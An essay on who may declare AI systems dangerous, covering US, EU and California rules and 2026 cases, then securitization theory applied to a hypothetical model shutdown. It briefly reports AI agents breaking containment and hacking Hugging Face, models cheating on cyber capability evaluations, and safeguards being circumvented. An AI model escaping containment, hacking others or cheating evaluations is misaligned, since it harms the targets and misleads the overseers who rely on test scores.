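# Who may declare an AI system dangerous, and what the declaration allows

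## What it means to declare an AI system dangerous

A declaration that an AI system is dangerous is a statement that changes what people may or must do about that system. Companies issue these declarations about their own models, while government agencies, courts, legislatures and heads of government issue them about models that others have built. Most of the systems are frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the limit of current capability. The feared harms include large cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, and operators losing control of a system.

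What happens after a test finds a dangerous capability depends on who has the right to interpret the result and what their judgment permits. Suppose a laboratory finds that a new model can discover a flaw in widely used software and write working code to exploit it. The developer may publish the result as a warning in the document that accompanies the model and release the model anyway, or it may delay the release for some months while its engineers build safeguards. A government with the right legal power may order the model off the market because of the same result.

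The declaring authority is whoever has the right to declare an AI system dangerous. A power's trigger is the condition that must be met before the power can be used. Securitization is political scientists' term for the process by which people come to accept an issue as a threat to survival, and therefore accept exceptional measures they would otherwise refuse.

### Designations, incidents and emergency orders

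A capability designation is a formal finding that a model can do something harmful enough to trigger special rules, whether or not it has caused any harm. The main American example is the label "covered frontier model", which President Trump created in June 2026 with *Executive Order 14409*. The order directs several agencies to develop a classified process for testing the cyber capabilities of AI models and to set a threshold for the label. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency, decides which models are covered. The formal consequences are mild. A developer that chooses to take part gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and works with the government to select those partners. Under a further clause, none of this may be read as authorizing a mandatory license.

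Outsiders can't check how the label works in practice. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order does not define "covered frontier model". The White House finalized its testing framework in August but did not publish it, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still included the question of which models the framework covers.

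Some designations don't require testing the model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (elementary steps of arithmetic). President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 set its reporting threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes both figures as proxies, which is fair, since the amount of computation is relatively easy for a regulator to establish but only a rough guide to what the model can do.

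An incident declaration is an official or company statement that an AI system has caused, or nearly caused, serious harm. California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, provides an example. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), its "critical safety incidents" include the theft or alteration of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or loss of control of a model, if either results in death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The California Assembly's analysis of the bill describes a catastrophic risk as one that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Developers have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours to alert law enforcement if the threat is imminent. The report must also explain why the event qualifies, according to the statute's text as reproduced by CounselStack. Members of the public may report incidents too, but the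 developer will usually be the first to know about an incident and so the first to classify it. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a study from the American Enterprise Institute, reports that New York and Illinois have since passed incident-reporting laws.

Such a declaration mainly triggers reporting to the state, and even that depends on how the law defines an incident. In 2026 OpenAI agents broke containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports California's position that the breach did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The definition partly explains this. Each of the events that Davis Wright Tremaine list depends on harm already done, and for two of them the harm must be bodily. A break-in that injures nobody can therefore fall outside the legal definition, even if it alarms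 a whole industry.

An emergency order is a command to immediately restrict, suspend or shut down an AI system. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to disable both models for every customer to comply. It restored access to Fable 5 on July 1, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

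Different kinds of declaration can have the same consequence. For example, both a designation and an emergency order can lead to restricted access. A danger label can also apply to a whole supplier instead of one model, which usually excludes the supplier from government contracts. Even a mild label may matter a good deal if customers or insurers treat it as conclusive.

### Finding, judgment and authority

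People who say that a model "is dangerous" often conflate a technical finding, a judgment that the risk is unacceptable, and the authority to act on that judgment. The finding is a report of what the model did under stated conditions. Judging the risk means weighing that finding against the model's benefits, its safeguards, and the consequences of withholding it. Authority comes from law or from a position in a company. A junior researcher may have the finding and a firm view of the risk but no authority to act, while an official who has that authority may never see the finding.

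The finding usually comes from a capability evaluation. Evaluators pick a kind of harm, such as an attack on a company's network, and write tasks that stand in for the steps an attacker would have to take. They give the model tools and an isolated computer environment, run it on the tasks, often many times, and score the attempts. They also need a standard for interpreting the scores. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses the time human experts would take to do the tasks a model can complete. It concedes that such figures are "inexact predictors of performance", since models fail at some tasks that people do quickly and easily complete others that people find hard.

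Even as a measurement, the result depends on the conditions of the test. Evaluators have to cap the computing power an agent may spend on a task, and AISI has found that raising the cap changes the measured capability. A failure therefore shows only that the model did not complete the task within that budget. The result also applies only to the version tested. When AISI received a newer checkpoint (a later saved state) of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, that checkpoint completed both of AISI's simulated networks, which no model had done before. AISI also reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A score reached by cheating may overstate the skill the task was supposed to measure, so somebody has to read the transcripts before trusting the score.

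Even a perfect measurement would leave open who will get access to the model, whether defenders gain more from it than attackers, and whether other models on the market can already do the same. Anthropic and the government disagreed over the last question in June 2026. Anthropic said the flaws found with Fable 5 were minor and that other public models could find them, while the government, according to the company, treated a way around the model's safeguards as grounds for suspension. Better testing could establish whether other models match Fable 5, but not how much added risk is too much.

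Companies have tried to narrow this gap by writing thresholds in advance, with mixed success. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for dangerous capabilities, calls a capability "High" if it would "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm", and "Critical" if it presents a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. No test score corresponds to "significantly" or "meaningful", so applying them takes judgment. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which quotes these passages, gives OpenAI 25% for outside validation of its risk models because an internal body, the Safety Advisory Group, approves them. In mid-2025, according to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), xAI was the only developer whose framework named the benchmarks it would use, but it had not decided which scores would trigger which response.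 The same paper recommends that a government-led project set the threshold for reporting a capability well below the threshold for calling it intolerable. That seems right more generally, because people who disagree about what is unacceptable can still agree on what should be reported.

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) includes a scenario in which the people who judge a model's danger are not the people who decide what to do about it. A company tests a model whose weights it plans to publish and finds dangerous biological capabilities, so engineers add safeguards. Some of the company's scientists argue that new techniques could defeat the safeguards after release. Others argue that the safeguards are robust and that open release would help biodefense more than it would help attackers. The executives side with the less worried scientists and publish the weights,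 and within a few months someone finds a cheap way past the safeguards. Because this outcome is invented, it is not evidence that the more worried scientists are usually right. The scenario does show that people with the same test results can disagree because their forecasts and values differ, and that the executives made the decision because of the posts they held.

Wasil and colleagues then asked how a government would learn of such a case, and divided the work into detection, escalation and response. They found gaps in all three. Biden's 2023 order required developers to report safety test results, but a developer that noticed an alarming capability outside a formal test had no duty to tell anyone. A government staffer who received a warning might not know where to send it, and a senior official might not recognize, say, skill at AI research as a security threat. They wanted regular interviews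 with company employees, inspectors inside the companies, emergency drills, and "triggers" set in advance for starting a response plan.

Their paper is now partly out of date. President Trump rescinded the 2023 order on January 20, 2025, ending the reporting duties they hoped to strengthen. The 2026 order fills one gap they identified by making an official responsible for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold, but it covers only cyber capabilities and developers who volunteer.

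A government agency may lack the authority to act even when everyone agrees that an AI system is dangerous. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) argue that US agencies would need new legislation from Congress before they could make developers seek approval for a release. One reason they give is the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to clearly authorize decisions of great economic or political weight. They allow that existing emergency powers might cover a dangerous model in a true emergency. If so, an official who has no ordinary power to delay a release has a reason to call the situation an emergency.

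### Overreach, failure to act and capture

Overreach means using a danger declaration beyond what the threat justifies, or for some other purpose. Failure to act means that a real threat goes undeclared or is declared too late to matter. With a fixed body of evidence, reducing one error increases the other, because a lower threshold for declaring danger catches more dangerous models but also more harmless ones. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) calls the policymaker's version of this trade-off an "evidence dilemma", in which a premature response may entrench ineffective policies and a delayed one may leave society exposed. The paper presents SB 53 as a way to ease the dilemma, since companies disclose what they know, government verifies it, and later decisions rest on more evidence. Better evidence can reduce both errors at once, but it does not prevent someone from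 declaring a system dangerous for an ulterior purpose.

Every type of declaring authority is prone to both of these errors. A company might exaggerate the danger of its own model to attract attention, or to win rules that smaller rivals can't afford to meet, but it might also keep quiet about the danger. In another scenario from Wasil and colleagues, safety staff ask for a slowdown and the leadership refuses, arguing that a less careful competitor would otherwise get there first.

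A regulator overreaches if it orders a shutdown on evidence that would justify only a request for information, and fails to act if it waits until people have died. The Hugging Face breach may be a case of failure to act, although the state may well have applied SB 53 correctly. If so, any fault lay with those who wrote and signed the law's definition. Governor Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2024. In September 2026, amid alarm over rogue AI incidents, he ordered state agencies to draw up safety plans that revived parts of it, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

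On June 2, 2026, the president's administration disclaimed any licensing power, and ten days later it suspended two commercial models. A critic could say that it failed to act by relying on a voluntary scheme, which the Congressional Research Service notes leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part. A critic could also say that it overreached by suspending the models. These criticisms concern different powers and different evidence, so both could be true, or neither.

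Mark and Scher think governments usually fail by acting too late. The United States created the Federal Aviation Administration in response to a 1956 midair collision over the Grand Canyon, and Congress passed the Dodd-Frank financial reforms only after unemployment had peaked. The examples are suggestive, but each begins with a disaster, so they leave out warnings that officials heeded in time and false alarms.

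Capture is the control of a public power by an interest it was not meant to serve, whether a company, a faction or an official. It is best understood as a cause of the other two errors. A regulator under a developer's influence may leave that developer's model undeclared, or may declare a competitor's model dangerous. Either decision can look like an honest mistake to outsiders, especially when the threshold is classified and the framework unpublished, because only a few people can then compare how the regulator treated different models.

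### What different kinds of evidence can show

Theories of securitization explain how a claim of danger gains acceptance and what it then makes possible, but they are much less helpful for judging whether the danger is real. Statutes and executive orders establish who may declare a system dangerous and what may lawfully follow, but they don't show how officials will behave under pressure. The cases of 2026 provide evidence of how officials behave, though they are few and recent, and much of what the public knows about them comes from interested parties, including Anthropic, which gave its own account of the June order.

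Public health, aviation and finance have a longer record of declaring dangers than AI does, with outcomes that historians can check. The comparison is limited because a government can ground an aircraft but cannot recall model weights once someone has published or stolen them. Analyses of speeches, news and company documents can show who raises alarms and how often, but not whether the speakers believe them. Surveys record which powers people say they would accept. Experiments can test whether the speaker or the wording changes that acceptance, but the participants are usually volunteers who read about an invented threat and lose nothing if they misjudge it.

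## Securitization theory: how naming a threat justifies exceptional measures

The Danish political scientist Ole Wæver gave an early statement of securitization theory in his 1995 essay *Securitization and Desecuritization*. Barry Buzan, Wæver and Jaap de Wilde developed the theory at length in *Security* (1998). Scholars call these writers and their colleagues the Copenhagen School.

The Copenhagen School was writing during a dispute over how broadly to define "security". Traditionalists limited it to political and military matters, while others wanted to add the economy, the environment and much else. Wæver doubted both sides' assumptions that security exists before anyone talks about it and that more of it is always better. He asked instead what a government does when it calls something a security problem. This let the school study threats of any kind without treating every misfortune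 as a security issue. According to Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), the 1998 book covers five sectors (military, political, economic, societal and environmental) but reserves "security" in all of them for matters of survival.

### Security as a speech act

A speech act is an utterance that does something beyond describing the world. Someone who says "I promise," for example, makes a promise by saying it. Wæver took this idea from the philosophy of language and argued that "security" works the same way. When a state representative calls a development a security problem, the representative claims a special right to use whatever means are necessary to stop it.

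The special right rests on the argument that a threat to survival comes before everything else. A government can put off a dispute over school funding until next year, but if the state collapses there will be no school funding to dispute. Wæver took war as the model for this reasoning. In his reading of the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz, the decision to go to war is political, but a state already at war has to do what winning requires. Wæver thought the same logic could extend to economic or political conflicts, because it depends on a state's sovereignty being at stake, not on the use of weapons.

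In his account, elites hold the special right. Something is a security problem, he wrote, "when the elites declare it to be so", and he thought it hard to stop them from using the declaration for their own purposes. Anyone who tries to force change on them faces an opponent who can change the rules partway through.

His main example was Eastern Europe during the Cold War. Communist governments saw almost any contact between their citizens and the West as a possible threat to the system, which gave them a pretext for acting against people who went too far. The speech act also needed force behind it, which the governments had in their own police and, as a last resort, Soviet tanks.

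In 1989 the method stopped working. Wæver argues that the regimes had lost support among their own elites, so nobody wanted to call for order when the final crisis came. He described this as a speech-act failure. Earlier that year, he had written that a speaker who invokes security risks losing more authority from a failed appeal than from the original challenge. Yet he admitted that the collapse surprised him. The theory described the failure well afterwards but had not helped him predict it.

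### From the claim to the exceptional measure

Suppose a country's law lets a regulator suspend an AI model only after giving the developer 60 days' notice and a hearing. The security minister announces that a model released last week can break into the software that runs the national power grid. She says that a hostile government could use it to black out the country within days, and that the state might not survive the attack. She asks parliament to let her suspend the model tonight, without the hearing.

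The minister is the securitizing actor, the person who presents the issue as a threat. *‘Securitization’ revisited*, a review of the field, calls the thing that threatens the referent subject. Here that is the model, and arguably the hostile government too. The referent object is the thing that needs protecting, in this case the state.

The choice of referent object matters because the speaker has to present its survival as at stake. If the minister had said the model would put 100,000 people out of work, she would have raised a serious matter of economic policy but not a security issue in the Copenhagen School's sense. To make it one, she would also have to argue that mass unemployment could bring down the political order. In Wæver's account, a state survives by keeping its sovereignty and a society by keeping its identity. Some speakers claim to protect humanity as a whole, a move scholars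 call macrosecuritization.

Next, the minister has to establish urgency by explaining why the country can't wait 60 days. She says the attack could come first. Then she asks for a measure outside the normal rules, a suspension without a hearing. If the law already allowed immediate suspensions, she could give the same speech and use an ordinary power, and it would be less clear whether the theory applied.

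So far she has made only a securitizing move, because nobody has accepted her claim. According to the 1998 book, as quoted in *‘Securitization’ revisited*, an issue is securitized "only if and when the audience accepts it as such". The audience is the people the speaker has to convince. The move succeeds if the claim gains enough support for the minister to defend emergency action that she could not have defended before, even if Parliament doesn't pass the measure. This standard is vague, as the review points out, and researchers have struggled to say what would count as evidence of acceptance.

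There may also be several audiences that disagree with one another. In the review's example, Tony Blair took Britain into the Iraq war in 2003 with Parliament's formal agreement but without the public's moral support. The security minister could be in the same position if parliament voted for the suspension while most voters thought she was exaggerating. She could still act, because parliament is the "enabling audience", the one whose consent gives her the power to do so. The public's doubts might matter later, when she asked for an extension.

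A government has less control over whether foreign audiences accept its claim that something is a threat. *High vs. Low AGI* (Max, 2025) considers American attempts to present Europe's reliance on Chinese AI hardware as a security threat. European companies that have used the equipment without trouble may not accept the claim, and the US government cannot make them believe it.

### Why some claims succeed

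Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde named three "facilitating conditions" that make acceptance more likely without guaranteeing it: the form of the claim, the position of the speaker and the features of the alleged threat.

A claim has the right form if it follows a plot with a threat to survival, a point of no return and a possible way out. The minister's speech has all three. If the developer had already published the model's weights, the speech would offer no way out, because a suspension could not recall them. Her opponents could then agree that the model was dangerous and still reject the measure. The claim would also lack the right form if she called the model "concerning" and asked for a study, although that might be more accurate.

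The speaker's position is the authority that an audience grants to the person making the claim. A famous scientist may have it without holding an official post. A security minister has an advantage because people assume she has seen secret intelligence. The junior researcher who ran the test behind her warning might have given the same warning a week earlier to no effect.

The features of the threat matter because audiences more readily fear things they already regard as dangerous, such as tanks or polluted water. Here the minister can point to earlier cyberattacks and to a government her listeners already distrust. She would have a harder time warning that the model might escape its operators' control, since fewer people can picture that and there would be no human enemy. Wæver observed that security has traditionally concerned one will trying to override another, and he used this to explain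 why environmental damage, which is mostly unintentional, fits the category awkwardly. The same would presumably be true of an AI accident.

None of the three conditions requires the claim to be true. The features of the threat come closest, since a threat is easier to point to when there are real tanks on the border, but even then the audience has to find them frightening. A speaker with high office and a good plot can therefore win acceptance for a false alarm, which is likely to lead to overreach. A speaker who lacks both can fail to win acceptance for a true alarm, and the likely result is a failure to act.

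### The scale from ordinary politics to emergency

The 1998 book places public issues on a scale. An issue is non-politicized if the state leaves it alone and the public does not debate it. It is politicized once it is part of public policy, so that governments make decisions and spend money on it. At the far end is securitization. The book, as quoted in E-International Relations' *A Well-Intentioned Curse?*, describes this as the move that takes politics "beyond the established rules of the game".

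A model's skill at finding software flaws is non-politicized as long as only engineers discuss it. California politicized several such dangers when its legislature debated and passed SB 53. The minister's request would go further, because she wants to set aside a hearing the law guarantees.

An issue can also stay securitized for decades without dramatic speeches. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde noted that states build permanent institutions around lasting threats, and officials then no longer have to argue each time for secrecy or special budgets. Military defense is the obvious case, and dikes in the Netherlands have a similar status. A classified threshold for dangerous AI models could develop this way if officials came to impose restrictions under it without having to explain them. The "covered frontier model" label has not gone that far, since developers take part voluntarily.

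### Why the Copenhagen School prefers desecuritization

Desecuritization is the return of an issue from emergency handling to ordinary politics. Wæver summed up the aim as "less security, more politics!", which follows from how he defined his terms. He used "security" to mean that there is a security problem and somebody has taken measures against it, and "insecurity" to mean that there is a problem and nobody has. People are better off than in either condition when the problem has gone or they can deal with it by ordinary means, because then they have no reason to talk about security.

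Wæver had several reasons for distrusting the treatment of problems as emergencies, and he set out most of them when discussing the environment. Supporters of the phrase "environmental security" hoped it would mobilize governments, and he granted that it dramatized the problem effectively. But the label also shapes the response, because it suggests a threat from outside and a defense organized by the state, whereas much pollution comes from a country's own factories and farms. He cited Richard Moss's argument that the centralized state responses suited to a military attack are inappropriate for most environmental problems. Buzan likewise wanted to make producers and consumers count environmental costs rather than give the state emergency powers on an analogy with war.

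How well this reasoning applies to AI depends on the case. A central order is a reasonable tool if one company runs the dangerous model on its own computers, but a poor one if the danger comes from thousands of badly maintained systems that attackers could break into with any of several models. The minister might then protect the grid better by paying for repairs through the slow process of ordinary politics.

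The other reason is that once an issue counts as a matter of survival, those in charge can dismiss objections as a luxury, and the people who made that declaration usually gain the most. E-International Relations accordingly describes the Copenhagen School as seeing security as negative, a failure to handle an issue through normal politics.

Wæver's example of successful desecuritization is détente, the easing of tension between East and West in the 1970s and 1980s. Western politicians who wanted change in Eastern Europe found that direct pressure gave the regimes an excuse to invoke security. West Germany under Willy Brandt therefore accepted the status quo as a way to change it. With less reason to feel threatened, the Eastern governments could tolerate more travel, trade and argument. Wæver credited détente with softening the regimes in ways that made the revolutions of 1989 possible,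 but not with causing those revolutions.

In the minister's case, desecuritization might mean that the suspension expires after 30 days and parliament passes a law providing for a hearing within 48 hours. The developer could then contest the evidence and the regulator would have to give reasons, even if the model remained off the market throughout.

Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde generally preferred desecuritization, but they allowed that securitization may be the better choice in a particular situation. They arguably had to, because normal politics is sometimes too slow.

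### Carl Schmitt and the role of the audience

The idea of a special right to break the rules has a precursor in the work of the German jurist Carl Schmitt, who opened *Political Theology* (1922) with the sentence "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception." Schmitt argued that laws presuppose a normal situation, and that no constitution can list in advance every emergency or everything that an emergency may require. Somebody therefore has to decide that an emergency exists and what to do about it. Whoever can make that decision is the real sovereign, whatever the constitution provides. The resemblance is uncomfortable because Schmitt joined the Nazi Party in 1933 and the next year defended Hitler's political killings as lawful.

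In *Words, Images, Enemies* (2003), Michael Williams compared the Copenhagen School's securitization theory with Carl Schmitt's thought. He found that both hold that an existential threat lifts an issue out of ordinary politics and calls for a decision that the rules don't govern. In his reading, Schmitt's decision needs no justification, but the Copenhagen School treats securitization as a speech act, so the audience can demand reasons from the person making the claim and may reject them.

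In the minister's case, a follower of Schmitt would ask who can suspend the model and enforce the suspension. If the minister can do so even if parliament objects, she is sovereign in this matter and the debate is a formality. On Williams's reading, the debate is essential because members can ask to see the test results, call the developer's engineers as witnesses and vote against the suspension.

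The Copenhagen School's own texts differ on how much the audience matters. In Wæver's 1995 essay, elites make something a security problem by declaring it to be one, a position much closer to Schmitt than the 1998 book's. *WMD, WMD, WMD* explains the shift with the philosopher J. L. Austin's distinction between what a speaker does *in* saying something and what the speaker brings about *by* saying it. A minister warns parliament in the act of speaking, for example, but she convinces it only if the members believe her. The 1998 book moves from the first kind of act toward the second, because it describes a two-stage process in which an actor argues that there is a threat and an audience then becomes convinced.

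Some scholars doubt that the two accounts fit together. Stritzel (2007) quotes Buzan and Wæver's definition of securitization, which combines both accounts by describing a successful speech act that constructs a shared understanding. According to *‘Securitization’ revisited*, Stritzel regards the power of the utterance and the social process of persuasion as nearly separate centers of the theory. Vuori defends the speech-act version, partly because it keeps speakers responsible for what they do when they invoke security. That is a fair point, since a minister who raises a false alarm should not be able to shift all the blame onto the people who believed her.

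In practice, how much the audience distinguishes securitization theory from Schmitt's theory depends on what that audience can see and do. A parliament with access to the test results can refuse the minister for good reasons. If the results are classified and she needs the consent of only three colleagues, an audience still exists, but it offers little protection against a bad decision.

### What it means to call a threat constructed

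When securitization theorists call a threat "constructed", they mean that people have made the issue a security matter by making and accepting claims about it. The danger itself may be entirely real. Wæver argued against treating environmental damage as a security issue, but he added that the damage was no less serious for being unintentional. He held that using the security label is partly a political choice about how to handle a problem, and people can make that choice well or badly whether the problem is large or small.

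An audience's acceptance does not make a danger real. President George W. Bush persuaded a majority of Americans that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction ready for use, but the forces that invaded Iraq found no such stockpiles.

Although the theory calls threats constructed, a speaker cannot turn just anything into a security issue. As E-International Relations explains, the audience has to accept the claim, and audiences often refuse. The Copenhagen School also offers no general explanation of why people raise alarms. The minister may sincerely fear for the grid, or she may want to punish a company that has embarrassed her, and she could give the same speech in either case. Engineers have to establish whether the model can really black out the country, and parliament may have to vote before they finish.

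## Objections to securitization theory and tests for a justified alarm

Securitization theory offers no test of whether an alarm is justified, and the international relations scholar Rita Floyd has tried to supply one. Other critics think the theory misdescribes how issues come to be treated as security threats. They object that its audience is ill-defined, that its focus on speeches misses cases where this happens only through routines, or that it leaves out people who cannot safely speak.

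### Who has to be convinced

Thierry Balzacq argued in *The Three Faces of Securitization* (2005) that a claim of danger is more like an argument than a promise, because its success depends on the listeners' existing beliefs, their circumstances and the speaker's power. The Copenhagen School had said little about who these listeners are or what counts as their consent. Wertman and Kaunert (2022) still ranked the audience as the part of the theory most in need of work.

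*‘Securitization’ revisited*, a review that Balzacq co-wrote, describes several attempts to repair the theory. Mark Salter distinguishes popular, elite, technocratic and scientific settings, whose audiences have different expectations. A test score that alarms engineers may mean nothing to voters. Jackson, who studied trafficking in Central Asia, proposed treating a change of policy as the sign that an audience has accepted a claim. Outsiders can observe such a change, but policies change by degrees, and a government can change one without convincing anybody.

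The best reply to Balzacq is to look for the enabling audience, whose consent gives the speaker the power to act. This works well for many danger declarations, because the law names the people who have to agree. It also shows which powers need nobody's agreement. The director of the NSA decides which models are covered frontier models without having to persuade the public or Congress first. In such cases, asking who could have refused is more useful than asking who was convinced. Surveys and experiments can measure whether the public accepts a declaration, but the public may have no say in whether it takes effect.

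### Security without speeches

The French political scientist Didier Bigo and other researchers of the "Paris School" hold that most security work happens without speeches. Police officers, border guards and intelligence officers settle what counts as a threat through daily routines such as keeping lists, sharing databases and scoring people for risk. According to *‘Securitization’ revisited*, Bigo argues that these professionals came to handle migration, asylum, terrorism and drug trafficking as one connected set of problems. No minister had to declare asylum seekers similar to terrorists, since the officials who dealt with both used the same tools and shared the same outlook. Other ways of seeing asylum, such as a question of global injustice, lost ground. Balzacq similarly found that linking databases in the European Union's information systems extended the reach of security work and turned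 some staff into security professionals.

Defenders of the original theory can answer that if every database is an act of securitization, the word no longer distinguishes one thing from another. Floyd (2019), in *States, last resort and the obligation to securitize*, insists on a decisive moment when an emergency measure begins, because without one nobody could judge whether it was right to begin it. The Copenhagen School also allowed for institutions that keep a threat securitized without new speeches. In its account, though, the routine usually follows an argument that somebody once won, whereas for Bigo the routine may come first.

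Bigo's order of events fits AI well. A model can fall under special rules because its training used more operations than a threshold a regulator set years earlier, without anyone giving a speech about that model. Technical staff may choose the benchmark and the threshold before any politician takes an interest. Someone who watches only for emergency orders will therefore miss a threshold that catches harmless models or a set of tests that omits a dangerous skill.

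### People who cannot safely speak

Lene Hansen's objection, in *The Little Mermaid's Silent Security Dilemma* (2000), concerns people who put themselves in danger by raising the alarm. Her main case was honor killing in Pakistan. A woman who says publicly that her relatives may kill her can bring on the attack she fears, so she may keep quiet. A researcher who identifies security problems by looking for successful speech will miss hers and may mistake her silence for safety.

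One reply is that the theory explains how issues reach the security agenda and doesn't imply that every danger gets there. On that reading, silence about a danger shows who lacks the standing to speak. This is fair, but researchers still need another way to learn of the danger, such as hospital records or private interviews.

Engineers who report an alarming test result usually risk losing their job or being sued over a confidentiality agreement, which is much less than the women in Hansen's case risked. But the fear of speaking up has a similar effect on the public record. The number of incident declarations depends on how many people were able and willing to make one, so a year with few declarations may mean that the systems were safe or that people who knew otherwise said nothing. This is a good reason to have inspectors who examine systems without waiting for a report.

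### Threats and risks

Olaf Corry argued in *Securitisation and 'Riskification'* (2012), an article about climate policy, that people often warn of danger without asking for emergency powers. A speaker who "riskifies" an issue says that certain conditions could lead to harm, and asks for lasting precautions. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells apply this distinction to AI in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) and draw three consequences from Corry: security policy no longer needs an existential threat, it has to share attention with social and economic aims, and long-term planning replaces the criteria of emergency.

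Paul Roe makes a similar distinction in one of the essays that accompany Floyd's *Symposium introduction*, with the example of a wave of burglaries. The police can arrest the burglars, which removes the threat. Homeowners can put up fences and cameras, which leaves the burglars at large but makes break-ins less likely. The town can open youth centers that offer the young people involved a way into work. All three are security policies, but only the arrests resemble the emergency measures that securitization theorists study.

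Corry's argument limits the theory more than it refutes it, because Wæver may still be right about cases when somebody claims that survival is at stake. For AI, the distinction separates an order to shut down a model tonight from a rule that developers must test every model above a certain size. The testing rule is a precaution, and it can go wrong in its own ways. It overreaches if it outlasts the reason for it, and it amounts to a failure to act if the safety margin is too thin.

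### The charge of racism

In *Is Securitization Theory Racist?* (2020), Alison Howell and Melanie Richter-Montpetit argue that the theory rests on racist foundations. The Copenhagen School treats normal politics as reasoned debate and securitization as a departure from it. The two argue that this account makes an idealized Europe the standard of civilized politics, leaves out the violence of European colonialism, and casts Africa as a place of primal disorder. If they are right, desecuritization, which the school prefers, returns issues to a political order that was never peaceful for everyone.

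Wæver and Buzan rejected the charge in *Racism and Responsibility* (2020). They accused their critics of a "deepfake" method, which joined fragments of quotation into views that are not in the original texts. Readers can settle that dispute only by checking the quotations against those texts.

Howell and Richter-Montpetit's claim that normal politics does not protect everyone is empirical, and it has support that does not depend on their reading of Wæver and Buzan. The philosopher Jessica Wolfendale, writing in the same symposium as Roe, describes how the everyday working of American policing and health care exposes African Americans to violence and early death. She argues that this is an existential threat and that the state is part of it.

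So returning to ordinary procedure after a danger declaration does not guarantee fair treatment. A legislature could spend a year debating a rule that restricts access to a model by nationality, and the rule might still burden many people who pose no danger.

### Floyd's conditions for a just alarm

Floyd thinks the Copenhagen School's general preference for desecuritization is impractical when threats are real. Her 2011 article *Can Securitization Theory Be Used in Normative Analysis?* proposed that securitization is just if there is an objective existential threat, the referent object is morally legitimate and the response is appropriate. Her 2019 book *The Morality of Security* expanded this into a theory modeled on the just war tradition, the centuries-old arguments about when states may go to war and how they may fight.

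Floyd uses "securitization" to mean measures that most reasonable people would ordinarily find unacceptable, largely because of the harm they risk, and not just a speech that an audience accepts. She agrees that people construct security issues, but holds that only a real threat can justify breaking the usual rules. She judges whether a threat is real by the evidence available at the time, because officials who waited for certainty could act only after the event. In *When Is Securitization Morally Required?* (2024), she adds that officials are still culpable if the evidence they gathered does not approximate the facts.

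Floyd sets five conditions for starting emergency measures, three for carrying them out and three for ending them:

1. Just reason: there is an objective existential threat, meaning a sufficiently probable danger to the survival or essential character of a political or social order, an ecosystem, a species or individuals.
2. Just referent: the thing under threat deserves defending because it meets basic human needs. A state must also respect the needs of outsiders.
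3. Right intention: those who act sincerely intend to protect the thing they say they are protecting.
4. Proportionality of the decision: the expected good exceeds the expected harm, and the only good that counts is protection from the threat.
5. Chance of success: emergency measures are more likely to work than less harmful alternatives.
6. Proportionality of the measures: they are appropriate and aim only at this threat.
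7. Necessity: they are effective, cause the least overall harm possible, and do less harm to the referent object than abandoning them would.
8. Discrimination: the people who carry them out respect a limited set of relevant human rights.
9. Timing: just measures end when the threat has gone, and unjust measures end at once.
10. Action: officials ideally announce the end publicly, and stop both the measures and the security language immediately.
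11. Long-term aim: officials take restorative steps to prevent a new round of securitization.

Floyd set the bar so high that she thought there might be no real case that clears it.

### Testing a shutdown

In the earlier example, the security minister wants to suspend a model without the hearing that the law guarantees. Suppose government engineers have run the model 20 times against a copy of the power grid's control network, and it broke in during six of the runs. The police have also found that a hostile group bought access to the model under false names. The minister orders the developer to shut the model down for every customer, including hospitals that use it to schedule care.

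The six break-ins show what the model can do, but they don't establish an existential threat. A blackout of a few hours wouldn't qualify, but one that cut off heating and water for weeks in winter would, because Floyd counts threats that kill people indirectly. The minister therefore needs evidence about how long repairs would take as well as about the model. If they would take only a few hours, her case fails, since none of the other conditions for starting can hold without a just cause.

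A state that provides its people with power, water and physical safety is probably worth defending in Floyd's sense, if it also respects the needs of outsiders. A regime that wanted the model shut down because dissidents were using it would not meet Floyd's standard. The minister's sincerity is harder to establish, especially if the company has embarrassed her. Outsiders could check whether she treated another company's model the same way after a similar test result.

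Proportionality depends on estimates such as the chance of an attack, which nobody can measure directly. Suppose analysts put the chance of a successful attack in the next month at 2% and expect 5,000 deaths if it happens. The expected toll is 0.02 × 5,000, or 100 deaths, so a shutdown that halved the chance would save 50 expected lives. If the sudden loss of the model would cause five deaths in hospitals, the shutdown is proportionate. But if the real chance of an attack is 0.1%, the shutdown saves only 2.5 expected lives and does more harm than good.

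She also has to compare the shutdown with milder measures, such as blocking the suspicious accounts or disconnecting the grid's controls from the internet. If the attackers could switch to another model with the same skill, disconnecting the controls would probably work better and the shutdown would be unjustified. If she orders the shutdown, she should leave the developer's other products alone and let hospitals keep using a restricted version if that is safe. Once engineers have repaired the grid's software, she has to lift the order.

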